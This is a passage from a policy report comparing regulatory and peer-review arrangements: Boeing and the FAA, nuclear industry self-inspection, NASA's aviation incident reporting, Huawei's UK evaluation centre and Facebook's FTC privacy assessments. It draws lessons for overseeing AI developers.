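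Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing this change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. The training officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to avoid extra simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it.

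The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published its own findings in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in such roles reported undue pressure.

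A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days later, after most other major regulators.

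Until the first crash, the Boeing case differed from the other three because important officials lacked the information. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. After the first crash, ignorance is a much weaker excuse, because the FAA had its own estimate of the danger.

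Congress reformed delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act for the government, and must examine new safety-critical features itself before delegating work on them. Manufacturers must disclose important safety information and may not interfere with employees who act for the government. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these employees' unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still influence their pay and ranking for layoffs.

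A month before that report, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory, refitted it without four bolts, and made no record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers. It also criticised the FAA for failing to get Boeing to fix a recurring problem with such records.

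In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the task of issuing the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX, but this did not expose the fault. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspections. It sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited production to 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA has since returned some of the authority it took from Boeing. It renewed the authority of Boeing's delegated unit for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA doing the work in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the faults its inspectors find in their weeks with those Boeing reports in its own. The arrangement resembles the alternating bank examinations that revealed how lenient state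 examiners were, although Boeing knows in advance which weeks are the FAA's.

### Why officials held back

Officials usually had time to act:

| Case | Early warning | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | SEC staff knew of growing mortgage holdings before November 2005 | Collapse, March 2008 | More than 2 years |
| Northern Rock | Breach of capital rules, early 2007 | Run on the bank, September 2007 | About 6 months |
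| Southwest | FAA inspector's first concerns, 2003 | Disclosure of missed inspections, March 2007 | About 4 years |
| Boeing | FAA estimate of further crashes, December 2018 | Second crash, March 2019 | About 3 months |

Lack of expertise explains some of the inaction. Supervisors who mainly knew insurance were poorly equipped to question how Northern Rock raised money. The SEC's staff had relevant backgrounds but were too few to check the models of five complicated banks. An expert outside Boeing would have struggled to notice a risk that the documents did not describe. But more expertise would not have helped with Southwest, since the FAA's inspectors understood the danger and said so.

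The FAA's tendency to treat airlines as customers evidently did not depend on a legal duty to promote the industry. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to say that it conflicted with safety, and the customer service initiative followed seven years later. Staff who spend their days processing an airline's requests may come to treat it as a customer whatever the law says. James Kwak described a similar shared outlook among bank regulators, and the Southwest case is the best evidence for it here.

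Concern for a national champion is harder to prove, because officials rarely write down that they spared a firm for the sake of the economy. The RBS report contains an unusually clear document, a 2005 letter in which McCarthy assured the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the FSA used only a fraction of the supervisory resources that American regulators applied to banks of similar size. Politicians had repeatedly demanded that the FSA avoid burdens that might make British finance less competitive. In the United States, people worried that strict capital rules put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign banks.

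Boeing is one of America's largest exporters and was racing to match a new Airbus model. The House committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, for example over how much protection the 737 MAX's rudder cables needed from engine debris. This is evidence that the managers deferred to Boeing, but it does not show whether they did so because they were thinking of exports, trusted Boeing's engineers more than their own, or wanted to avoid delay.

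The Southwest inspector had another motive. He admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft, but had wanted to avoid a negative effect on the FAA. An adverse finding about a firm can also reflect badly on the officials who have overseen it for years, and the longer they have missed a fault, the more embarrassing it is to report. This gives a public body a reason to go easy on a firm even if it doesn't need the firm's permission or hope for anything from it.

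The agencies also had no reliable process for acting on concerns. The SEC's staff did not properly track the problems they noticed. The FSA had no trigger for reassessing Northern Rock when its business became riskier, and at the FAA a single inspector could accept and close a disclosure. Auditors are trained to look for missing procedures, so their reports may overemphasize them. But such gaps are easy to fix, and fixing them does not require proving what an official was thinking.

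### The case for delegation

The strongest defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. Between February 2009 and the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, accidents on large US airlines killed one passenger. An advisory committee that the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an important part of it. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than outsiders do, and delegation lets the government concentrate on the riskiest questions.

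The government would also struggle to do the work itself. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that taking over all the delegated tasks would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even if that estimate was too high, the FAA had only 45 people overseeing a unit of 1,500 and could not have replaced that unit quickly. The agency would have had to recruit many of the new staff from the manufacturers.

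The safety record is real, but it is weak evidence about the version of delegation that failed, because most aircraft flying in those years had been certified when the FAA still chose its representatives at Boeing. The 737 MAX was one of the first airliners to go through the whole certification process under a unit that Boeing managed. Accident rates can also stay low for years after one of many checks weakens.

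The main inquiries wanted the FAA to keep control of unfamiliar and dangerous features, and to protect the people who checked the rest. They did not make the proposal that the cost estimate addresses. What they wanted is difficult because officials must know which features are new. According to the House committee, Boeing employees worried in 2013 that describing the flight-control software as a new function would lead to more scrutiny and training. They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

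## Arrangements that lasted: nuclear peer review and confidential aviation reporting

Two American safety arrangements have lasted more than 45 years, and both began after an accident that a warning might have prevented. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure that operators of similar reactors learned of the incident. In March 1979, the same fault and the same mistake melted part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

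Aviation had already had a similar experience, described in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots about the error, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

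### An inspector that the industry owns

The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial plant has belonged to it ever since. Its board is made up of its own chief executive and those of member companies, and members' dues fund nearly all of its roughly $110 million budget. INPO is therefore a third-party assessor that depends on the firms it assesses, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

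INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant. The largest teams have 18 to 25 people, including engineers and managers from other companies. They watch the plant's crews handle simulated emergencies, observe maintenance and refuelling where they can, and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond federal rules. They then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tell the company's chief executive what they found. INPO has about 305 permanent staff and expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, so team members also take ideas back to their own companies.

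Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO's early years, describes a closed annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had been rated, with the companies named. An executive with a poorly rated plant had to face colleagues who believed that another accident anywhere could close their own plants. The book's title refers to this belief.

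A bad rating also raises a company's insurance costs. Most American nuclear companies insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which receives INPO's evaluations, and the results affect what members pay. If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

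Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may watch an evaluation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only if the company that runs the plant agrees, and INPO does not give the NRC its ratings. But when INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the company to report the breach. If the company does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. Rees compared the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, a threat INPO did not have to use as long as its members cooperated.

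### Peach Bottom

Problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested whether INPO would act against one of its own members. In December 1985 an INPO study concluded that the company's performance was still declining, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". INPO had found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their work, and Pate warned that poor control of radioactive material could contaminate land outside the plant.

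The company did not fix the problems. On 31 March 1987, more than a year after Pate's letter, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 Pate wrote again, to a committee of the company's board, and INPO wanted the letter made public because it was so serious. Later that month the company assured the NRC that it was acting on Pate's recommendations as part of its plan to restart the plant. The company's president resigned soon afterwards and its chairman retired early. That summer the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, which it called the largest penalty ever for a utility licensee (NRC 1988). It also fined some of the company's employees.

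INPO had identified the problem early and stated it bluntly, unlike the SEC's staff with Bear Stearns. But for over a year its criticism had little effect. Its letter to the board came nine months after the shutdown, when Philadelphia Electric was paying for replacement power and could not restart without the NRC's permission. The case is good evidence that peers will reach harsh conclusions about each other, but it does little to show that they can enforce those conclusions without a regulator.

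INPO's leaders also shared a background with people on both sides of the dispute. Its first presidents came from the US Navy's nuclear programme, and Rees credits that programme with much of INPO's insistence on high standards. A Pennsylvania utility commissioner complained in 1988 that the NRC's chairman, two of the executives then responsible for Peach Bottom and the newest member of the company's board were all former nuclear navy admirals. A shared outlook can make regulators more deferential, as it seems to have done in banking before 2008, but here it may have made INPO's inspectors stricter. The effect probably depends on whether that outlook demands high standards.

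### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, still covered the hole. The workers found it by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

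The leak had gone on for more than four years, EHS Today reports, so there had been plenty of time to find the damage deliberately. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to prevent it. NRC inspectors found that signs of corrosion dated from at least 1998 and that the company had missed several chances to notice them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. During refuelling in 2000, the plant had shown the NRC's resident inspector a picture of rust and acid deposits on the lid.

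The NRC's power to shut the plant did not help much either. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision. The company had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

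INPO's teams should have visited at least once during those four years, and probably twice. Either they missed the corrosion, which would mean that INPO needed better inspectors, or they noticed signs of it and could not get the company to act, which would mean that INPO needed more influence. Outsiders cannot tell which, because INPO's evaluations are confidential. In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to look for this kind of leak at similar reactors.

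### The price of confidentiality

INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they know their words will stay inside the industry. It asks members to keep its documents out of lawsuits and not to use its information for competitive advantage. The argument is plausible, and Pate would probably have written less bluntly to the chairman in 1986 if the letter had been meant for publication.

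But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. INPO reports that far fewer plants now get low ratings. Plants may have improved, or INPO may have become more generous, and nobody outside can re-grade a sample to find out. Researchers could detect lenient supervisors in the alternating examinations of American banks only because they could see both sets of ratings.

This is less serious than it would otherwise be because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its findings, so the public does not depend on INPO. Some results are also easy to count. The typical American reactor now produces over 93 per cent of the electricity it could, and a plant that keeps having emergencies cannot do that. INPO also admits that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and that the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious equipment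 and operating failures from their 2021 level.

INPO's contribution to the long-term improvement is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running. In an interview for the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the companies' own staff and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

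### Why pilots report to NASA

In May 1975, five months after the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots to report dangerous incidents and promised not to punish most of those who did. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by William Reynard, explains that pilots doubted the promise. They would not at first confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Reynard directed, opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it but does not learn who sent a report unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

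Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. The first stops the FAA from using a report as evidence against the person who wrote it. Reynard considers this essential. The second spares the person a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, and it has four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to do the job.
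- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still put the violation on record. It narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether the waiver should exist at all. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended the whole programme, because the FAA could not have kept excusing so much while trying to enforce the law. The limits also stop a pilot from repeatedly breaking the same rule and escaping punishment by reporting it each time, as Southwest Airlines did with its missed inspections.

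The waiver has value only because the FAA punishes pilots. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace and suspects that radar recorded it has good reason to send NASA a report that evening. If the FAA never penalised anyone, NASA would have to rely solely on people's desire to help others avoid the same mistake, which seems to motivate many who report.

### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the steps:

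1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a form, online or by post. A strip at the top carries the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. Reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If the report describes a current hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
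4. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail.
5. They remove anything that could identify the reporter, return the strip as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
6. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

After one alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on a closed area that pilots might mistake for a taxiway in bad weather.

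The system received about 400 reports a month at first. In June 2026 it received 11,992, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), and its total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. Some of the growth comes from airlines' own reporting programmes, which now forward reports to NASA electronically. The figures do not show whether flying has become more or less safe, because reports can increase when people make more mistakes or when they become more willing to admit them.

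NASA does not verify the reports and has no authority to correct a hazard. It issued 35 alerts in June 2026, about one for every 340 reports it received. Linda Connell, a former director of the system, once told InvestigateWest that its analysts fully processed only about 20 per cent of reports, and that funding had stayed flat since 1997 while reports multiplied. People can therefore trust a reporting system for decades even though much of what they report goes unused.

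### The airline programmes that lapsed

Airlines also run their own version, called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Employees report mistakes to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA, which usually responds with training instead of punishment. American Airlines started the first programme in 1994. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators were running nearly 170 programmes, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

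Pilots were evidently willing to report their own mistakes even when the FAA took part, provided that the rules protected them. At American, they came to fear their employer instead. According to NBC DFW, their union accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for accidental lapses, and wanted stronger protection for pilots who came forward. The FAA, the airline and the union had to agree to renew each programme every two years. American's came up for renewal in October 2008, during contract negotiations, and the airline and the union let it end. Programmes for pilots at Comair and US Airways lapsed around the same time, and Delta's had been closed since 2006.

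All sides said they wanted the programmes back. Delta and its pilots agreed on a new version in January 2009, and American and its union restored theirs that March. According to a union memo quoted by FlightGlobal, the new agreement gave pilots the protections they needed and kept the features the airline required.

William Voss, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, blamed the renewal rule, which he said made the programmes too easy to derail. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the largest pilots' union, wanted to keep it. He argued that the programmes depend on trust between particular people, which has to be rebuilt when those people change. Both have a point, but a fixed renewal date lets either side withhold renewal during an unrelated dispute. A regular review that changes the terms while the programme continues by default would meet Kay's concern with less risk.

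### Causes and luck

Four features stand out in the arrangements that lasted: members suffer for each other's failures, the person to whom someone admits a mistake cannot punish them for it, any immunity is narrow, and a regulator with real power backs the arrangement. But anyone who studies only arrangements that lasted will find features that failed ones had too.

Nuclear and chemical companies both had a shared fate, in that an accident at one company could hurt the whole industry. Yet the chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, did not make its members clean up faster. The nuclear industry's program, INPO, also had thorough inspections, ratings that peers could see, and an insurer that read the reports. Shared fate probably helps explain why nuclear executives accepted such intrusive inspections, but it does not explain why the inspections worked.

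The evidence is better for sending reports to a body without enforcement duties, because the FAA tried confidential reporting twice within a year. Pilots distrusted the version the FAA ran itself but used the one NASA ran. This is only one comparison, and NASA's stricter handling of names may have mattered as much as its lack of enforcement power. ASAP shows that a neutral recipient is not always necessary, although that programme has broken down more easily.

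Narrow immunity may do more to help a reporting arrangement last than to make its reports honest. Broader immunity would attract at least as many reports, until a scandal turned the public or Congress against it. The Peach Bottom case suggests that the regulator's power was decisive, but at Davis-Besse the NRC had the same power and used it too late.

Some of the success was luck. Workers at Davis-Besse found the hole before the lining burst, and after a major accident there the public might have stopped tolerating an inspector that answers to the industry. Pilots also have an unusually direct interest in safety because, as Reynard points out, they are usually in the accident themselves. No reporting scheme can create that interest in people who work far from the harm.

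### Would rival AI developers behave like nuclear operators?

When INPO began in 1979, most American power companies had a local monopoly. A household in Philadelphia could not switch to a company with a safer reactor, so no company gained customers from another's accident. Suppose instead that six AI developers compete for customers and each has sales of 100. One has a serious accident, and half its customers move to the other five, which gain 10 each. If public alarm and new rules cost each rival 5, each is still better off than before the accident. The developers have reason to help each other stay safe only if an accident would cost each rival more than 10. For the power companies, the gain from another's accident was close to zero, so almost any loss gave them a reason to help prevent one.

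By this reasoning, AI developers share an interest in preventing the worst accidents but not ordinary ones. A disaster that led governments to halt development everywhere would hurt all developers, whereas a model that leaks customers' data or gives dangerous medical advice mostly helps its maker's rivals. Developers might therefore cooperate sincerely on extreme risks while hiding smaller failures that could give early warning of a disaster.

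Competition does not necessarily ruin an established peer review system. Some American nuclear companies now compete to sell electricity, and INPO has kept all its members. The economist Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 paper that safety did not get worse at reactors sold into competitive markets, and that it improved by some measures. But electricity is the same whoever makes it, so an engineer visiting another company's plant learns little that would win customers. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI developer could learn how to build a better product. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors instead of engineers borrowed from other developers, and it would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that visitors bring.

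A similar arrangement for AI companies would also have to begin under different conditions. Nuclear executives accepted INPO after an accident had shown them that one company's failure could harm the rest, and the NRC could already close their plants. UK AISI and CAISI have no such power of their own.

The aviation model depends less on relations between companies, because individual employees file the reports. AI staff would still need protection from their employers, whom they probably have more reason to fear than any regulator. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can delete an airline's name and keep the useful details, because many crews fly the same approach in the same kind of aircraft. With only half a dozen frontier developers, a description of a strange event during training might identify the company, and perhaps the engineer, to anyone in the field. The organisation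 receiving the reports would have to withhold much more than NASA does, so other developers would learn less.

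## Agreements with technology firms: Huawei, Facebook and cyber-threat sharing

Britain made Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, submit to regular outside assessments, and the United States did the same with Facebook. Both governments eventually let the public read the results. Both companies paid their assessors. Huawei's assessors wrote increasingly harsh reports, while Facebook's approved its privacy controls during one of the best-known privacy failures of the decade.

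### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for a large upgrade. The companies signed a contract in 2005, but officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The government had a legal power to intervene, but officials thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it would be too serious. The government would also have had to compensate BT. The security services were concerned that China might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt British communications.

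As other operators also bought from Huawei, the government persuaded the company to open an evaluation centre to examine its products and source code for weaknesses. The centre began work in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it and employed its staff, who were British nationals and had to pass government security vetting. Their director had worked for 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

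The parliamentary committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. It also found that Huawei did not begin to release all the necessary code until March 2012, and that two of the five operators using Huawei's equipment did not use the centre. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could see the company's internal list of defects and press its engineers for repairs, while outside contractors could not. The committee was not convinced, since GCHQ staff would not have had a contractor's commercial conflicts.

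The government kept the centre's staff as Huawei employees anyway. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explained that Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for anyone outside the company. But the review gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and proposed an oversight board with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy chair. Each year the board would receive a technical assessment from GCHQ and an audit of the centre's independence. Huawei still paid the inspectors, but it had much less influence over who led them and who judged their work.

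### Seven annual reports

The board began work in 2014 and published its first report the following year. Its conclusions changed as the inspectors learned more:

| Report | Board's main conclusion | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Slow recruitment and vetting of staff |
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Complex networks left an "assurance gap" |
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Incomplete source code; software builds not repeatable |
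| 2018 | "Limited assurance" | The same build problem across several product lines |
| 2019 | "Limited assurance" | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; no material progress |
| 2020 | "Limited assurance" | More vulnerabilities; limited progress |
| 2021 | No overall improvement in software quality | Old faults repaired, but similar new ones found |

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) rested on only five evaluations of individual products and four of products working together in an operator's network. The board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) described subtler and more serious findings, three of which required action on equipment already in use. In both reports, the board still advised the government that the risks were under control.

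After that, the main problem was whether the code the inspectors read matched the software that operators ran. A computer translates source code into a binary, the version that a machine can execute. If inspectors cannot produce an equivalent binary from the code they read, they may have examined the wrong program. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of its source code, and Huawei's engineers could not reliably build the same program twice.

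In its 2017 report, the board nevertheless concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that the 2017 report had already described the build problem as limiting the assurance anyone could give. The technical findings had therefore worsened a year before the main conclusion did, and anyone who read only the 2017 summary would have missed the most important change since the centre opened.

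Huawei then sent all its code again, ahead of schedule, and worked with the inspectors on four trial products. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei managed a repeatable build of one, but no British operator could install that version. The inspectors evaluated 39 products in 2018 and found many basic faults, including default login details that an attacker could guess. Huawei said it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, which the board called "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

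This arrangement became more critical of Huawei over time, whereas many others become more deferential. This was partly because the centre had better tools and more staff, growing from 22 people in January 2013 to 39 at the end of 2019. The inspectors also did not have to clear their findings with Huawei first. Since 2012 they had sent each finding to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, and in rare cases they delayed giving Huawei the details so that Britain could protect its networks.

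Huawei paid its inspectors, as the plants in Gujarat had paid their auditors, but GCHQ led the selection of the inspectors' managers and the government received their reports directly. The comparison suggests that a firm's money does less harm when the firm does not choose the assessor or see the findings first. But Huawei was also unusually easy to criticise because British and American politicians already distrusted it. An official therefore probably risked more by missing a fault than by reporting one. An inspector of a popular domestic company would face the opposite pressure.

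Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the board's 2019 report confirmed that the company's equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in, according to Huawei (2019). On this point, the board had reported only that British officials did not believe the defects they had found came from Chinese state interference. The inspectors could not have ruled out a backdoor, because they were not sure they had examined the software that was running.

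### What Huawei repaired

Huawei was better at fixing individual faults than at changing the way it worked. Many of its circuit boards in British networks ran an old operating system whose supplier would soon stop supporting it. Replacement began 18 months after British officials identified the problem, according to the oversight board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left 25 per cent still to be dealt with.

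In 2019 the inspectors found critical weaknesses in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major fault, so British officials required it to rewrite the code. By the end of 2020 it had repaired everything the inspectors had reported. Yet the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. Repairing a listed fault is a small, visible task, while changing how thousands of engineers build software for 140 countries is expensive, and Britain was only one customer.

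The operators could also ignore the findings. One installed a text-message system despite problems the inspectors had raised, and by the 2018 report it had still not moved to a version they could evaluate.

The board argued that finding so many defects showed the model was working properly. That is a fair description of the inspections, from which the government and the operators learned of dangers they could then guard against. The board also published what it called its full analysis, with no secret annex, even though Huawei executives sat on the board and its members had to agree. But the arrangement had largely failed to make Huawei's products safer in general. Nobody can say how much worse Huawei was than its competitors, because Britain had no comparable arrangement for any other supplier.

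Cooperation was somewhat strained in 2020. Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and the letter giving the centre's director control of its budget and staffing expired in December before the company issued a new one. A contractual matter also limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre tested. By then Britain had decided to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment, so the company had less to gain from a good relationship. In theory, a firm in this position will cooperate less, but the evidence that this happened here is weak. The pandemic disrupted work, and the board blamed the contractual problem on uncertainty about a new telecoms law and found that the late deliveries had done no harm.

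The auditors, Ernst & Young, still concluded that the centre was independent. Their audit covered matters such as its budget, hiring and procurement, but not the quality of the testing or whether the whole arrangement made sense. A clean audit was therefore little evidence that Huawei's products were safe.

### Why Britain removed the equipment

In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government let Huawei stay. It capped the company's share at 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the network and kept it out of the rest, as Tech Monitor (2020) reports. In July the government reversed this decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and telling operators to remove existing equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

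Between the two decisions, in May 2020, American sanctions restricted the supply of chips that Huawei had designed, wherever they were made, if the manufacturing process used American technology. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ responsible for cyber security, concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or recreate decades of chip-making technology. Either would produce equipment that was very hard to check. The sanctions also prevented Huawei from sending some equipment and designs to its evaluation centre, which was legally part of the company. Huawei later moved the centre into a separate firm to get round this.

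The NCSC said that the American rule drove the change in its advice, and the oversight board had no input into the 2020 decisions. The UK Government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* defined some of the banned equipment by whether Huawei had altered its manufacture or supply chain because of the American rule. Without the sanctions, the January policy would probably have lasted longer.

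The board's findings still had some influence. The NCSC cited Huawei's software engineering record as a reason to doubt that the company could redesign its products safely. A supplier with a better record might have persuaded officials to wait.

The 2027 deadline went beyond the NCSC's published analysis, which still allowed operators to use their existing 5G equipment. The NCSC had also warned that removing Huawei from every British network, fixed and mobile, would be riskier than keeping it. Politics probably explains part of the difference, since 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled against their own government in March 2020 to demand Huawei's complete removal from 5G.

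### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had more legal power over Facebook than Britain had over Huawei. In 2011 it accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. For example, when someone shared a post only with friends, the apps those friends used might also have had access to it.

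The FTC usually could not fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it settled for a 20-year order, which became final in August 2012. The order required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess that programme every two years. The FTC could seek fines if Facebook broke the order. Facebook selected and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

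In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz app to collect Facebook data. Roughly 300,000 people installed it, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. Much of it went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *The Guardian* revealed the link in December 2015. Facebook demanded that those involved delete the data, and accepted their word that they had. It did not tell the affected users until 2018, after a former employee of the consultancy had spoken to the press.

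PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2015, during which Kogan gathered the data, and again for the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned what had happened to it. For the second period, PwC concluded that the controls had worked well enough throughout to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

PwC may have done roughly what the order asked. It tested whether Facebook's privacy controls existed and operated as management had described them. The order did not tell the assessor to investigate what outside developers did with the data, or require Facebook to report every misuse it discovered. In 2018 the lawyer Megan Gray criticised the FTC's privacy assessments in general for relying so heavily on companies' own claims, which was also a weakness of certification under Responsible Care.

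The FTC could have pressed harder, but in 2019 it had only about 40 employees working full time on privacy and data security for the entire country. Few others could help because of the secrecy. The public saw a redacted version of the 2017 assessment only in April 2018, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had requested it under freedom of information law. The scandal had already broken by then. If the FTC had published the assessment in 2017, anyone who remembered the *Guardian* story could have asked why PwC was satisfied.

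### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, about 9 per cent of its revenue the year before. The company also accepted a stricter order, which took effect in 2020:

- The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on management's assertions.
- Facebook must not mislead the assessor, and must report incidents in which outsiders misuse the data of 500 or more users.
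- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and faces personal civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.
- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg alone cannot dismiss its members.

Although Facebook still pays the assessor, the first assessment under the new order, in 2021, was much more critical. The FTC said in 2023 that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. As with Huawei, assessors paid by the company could reach adverse findings when their instructions allowed it. The new instructions may not be the only cause, because Facebook also had a new assessor, who knew how badly the earlier assessments had turned out.

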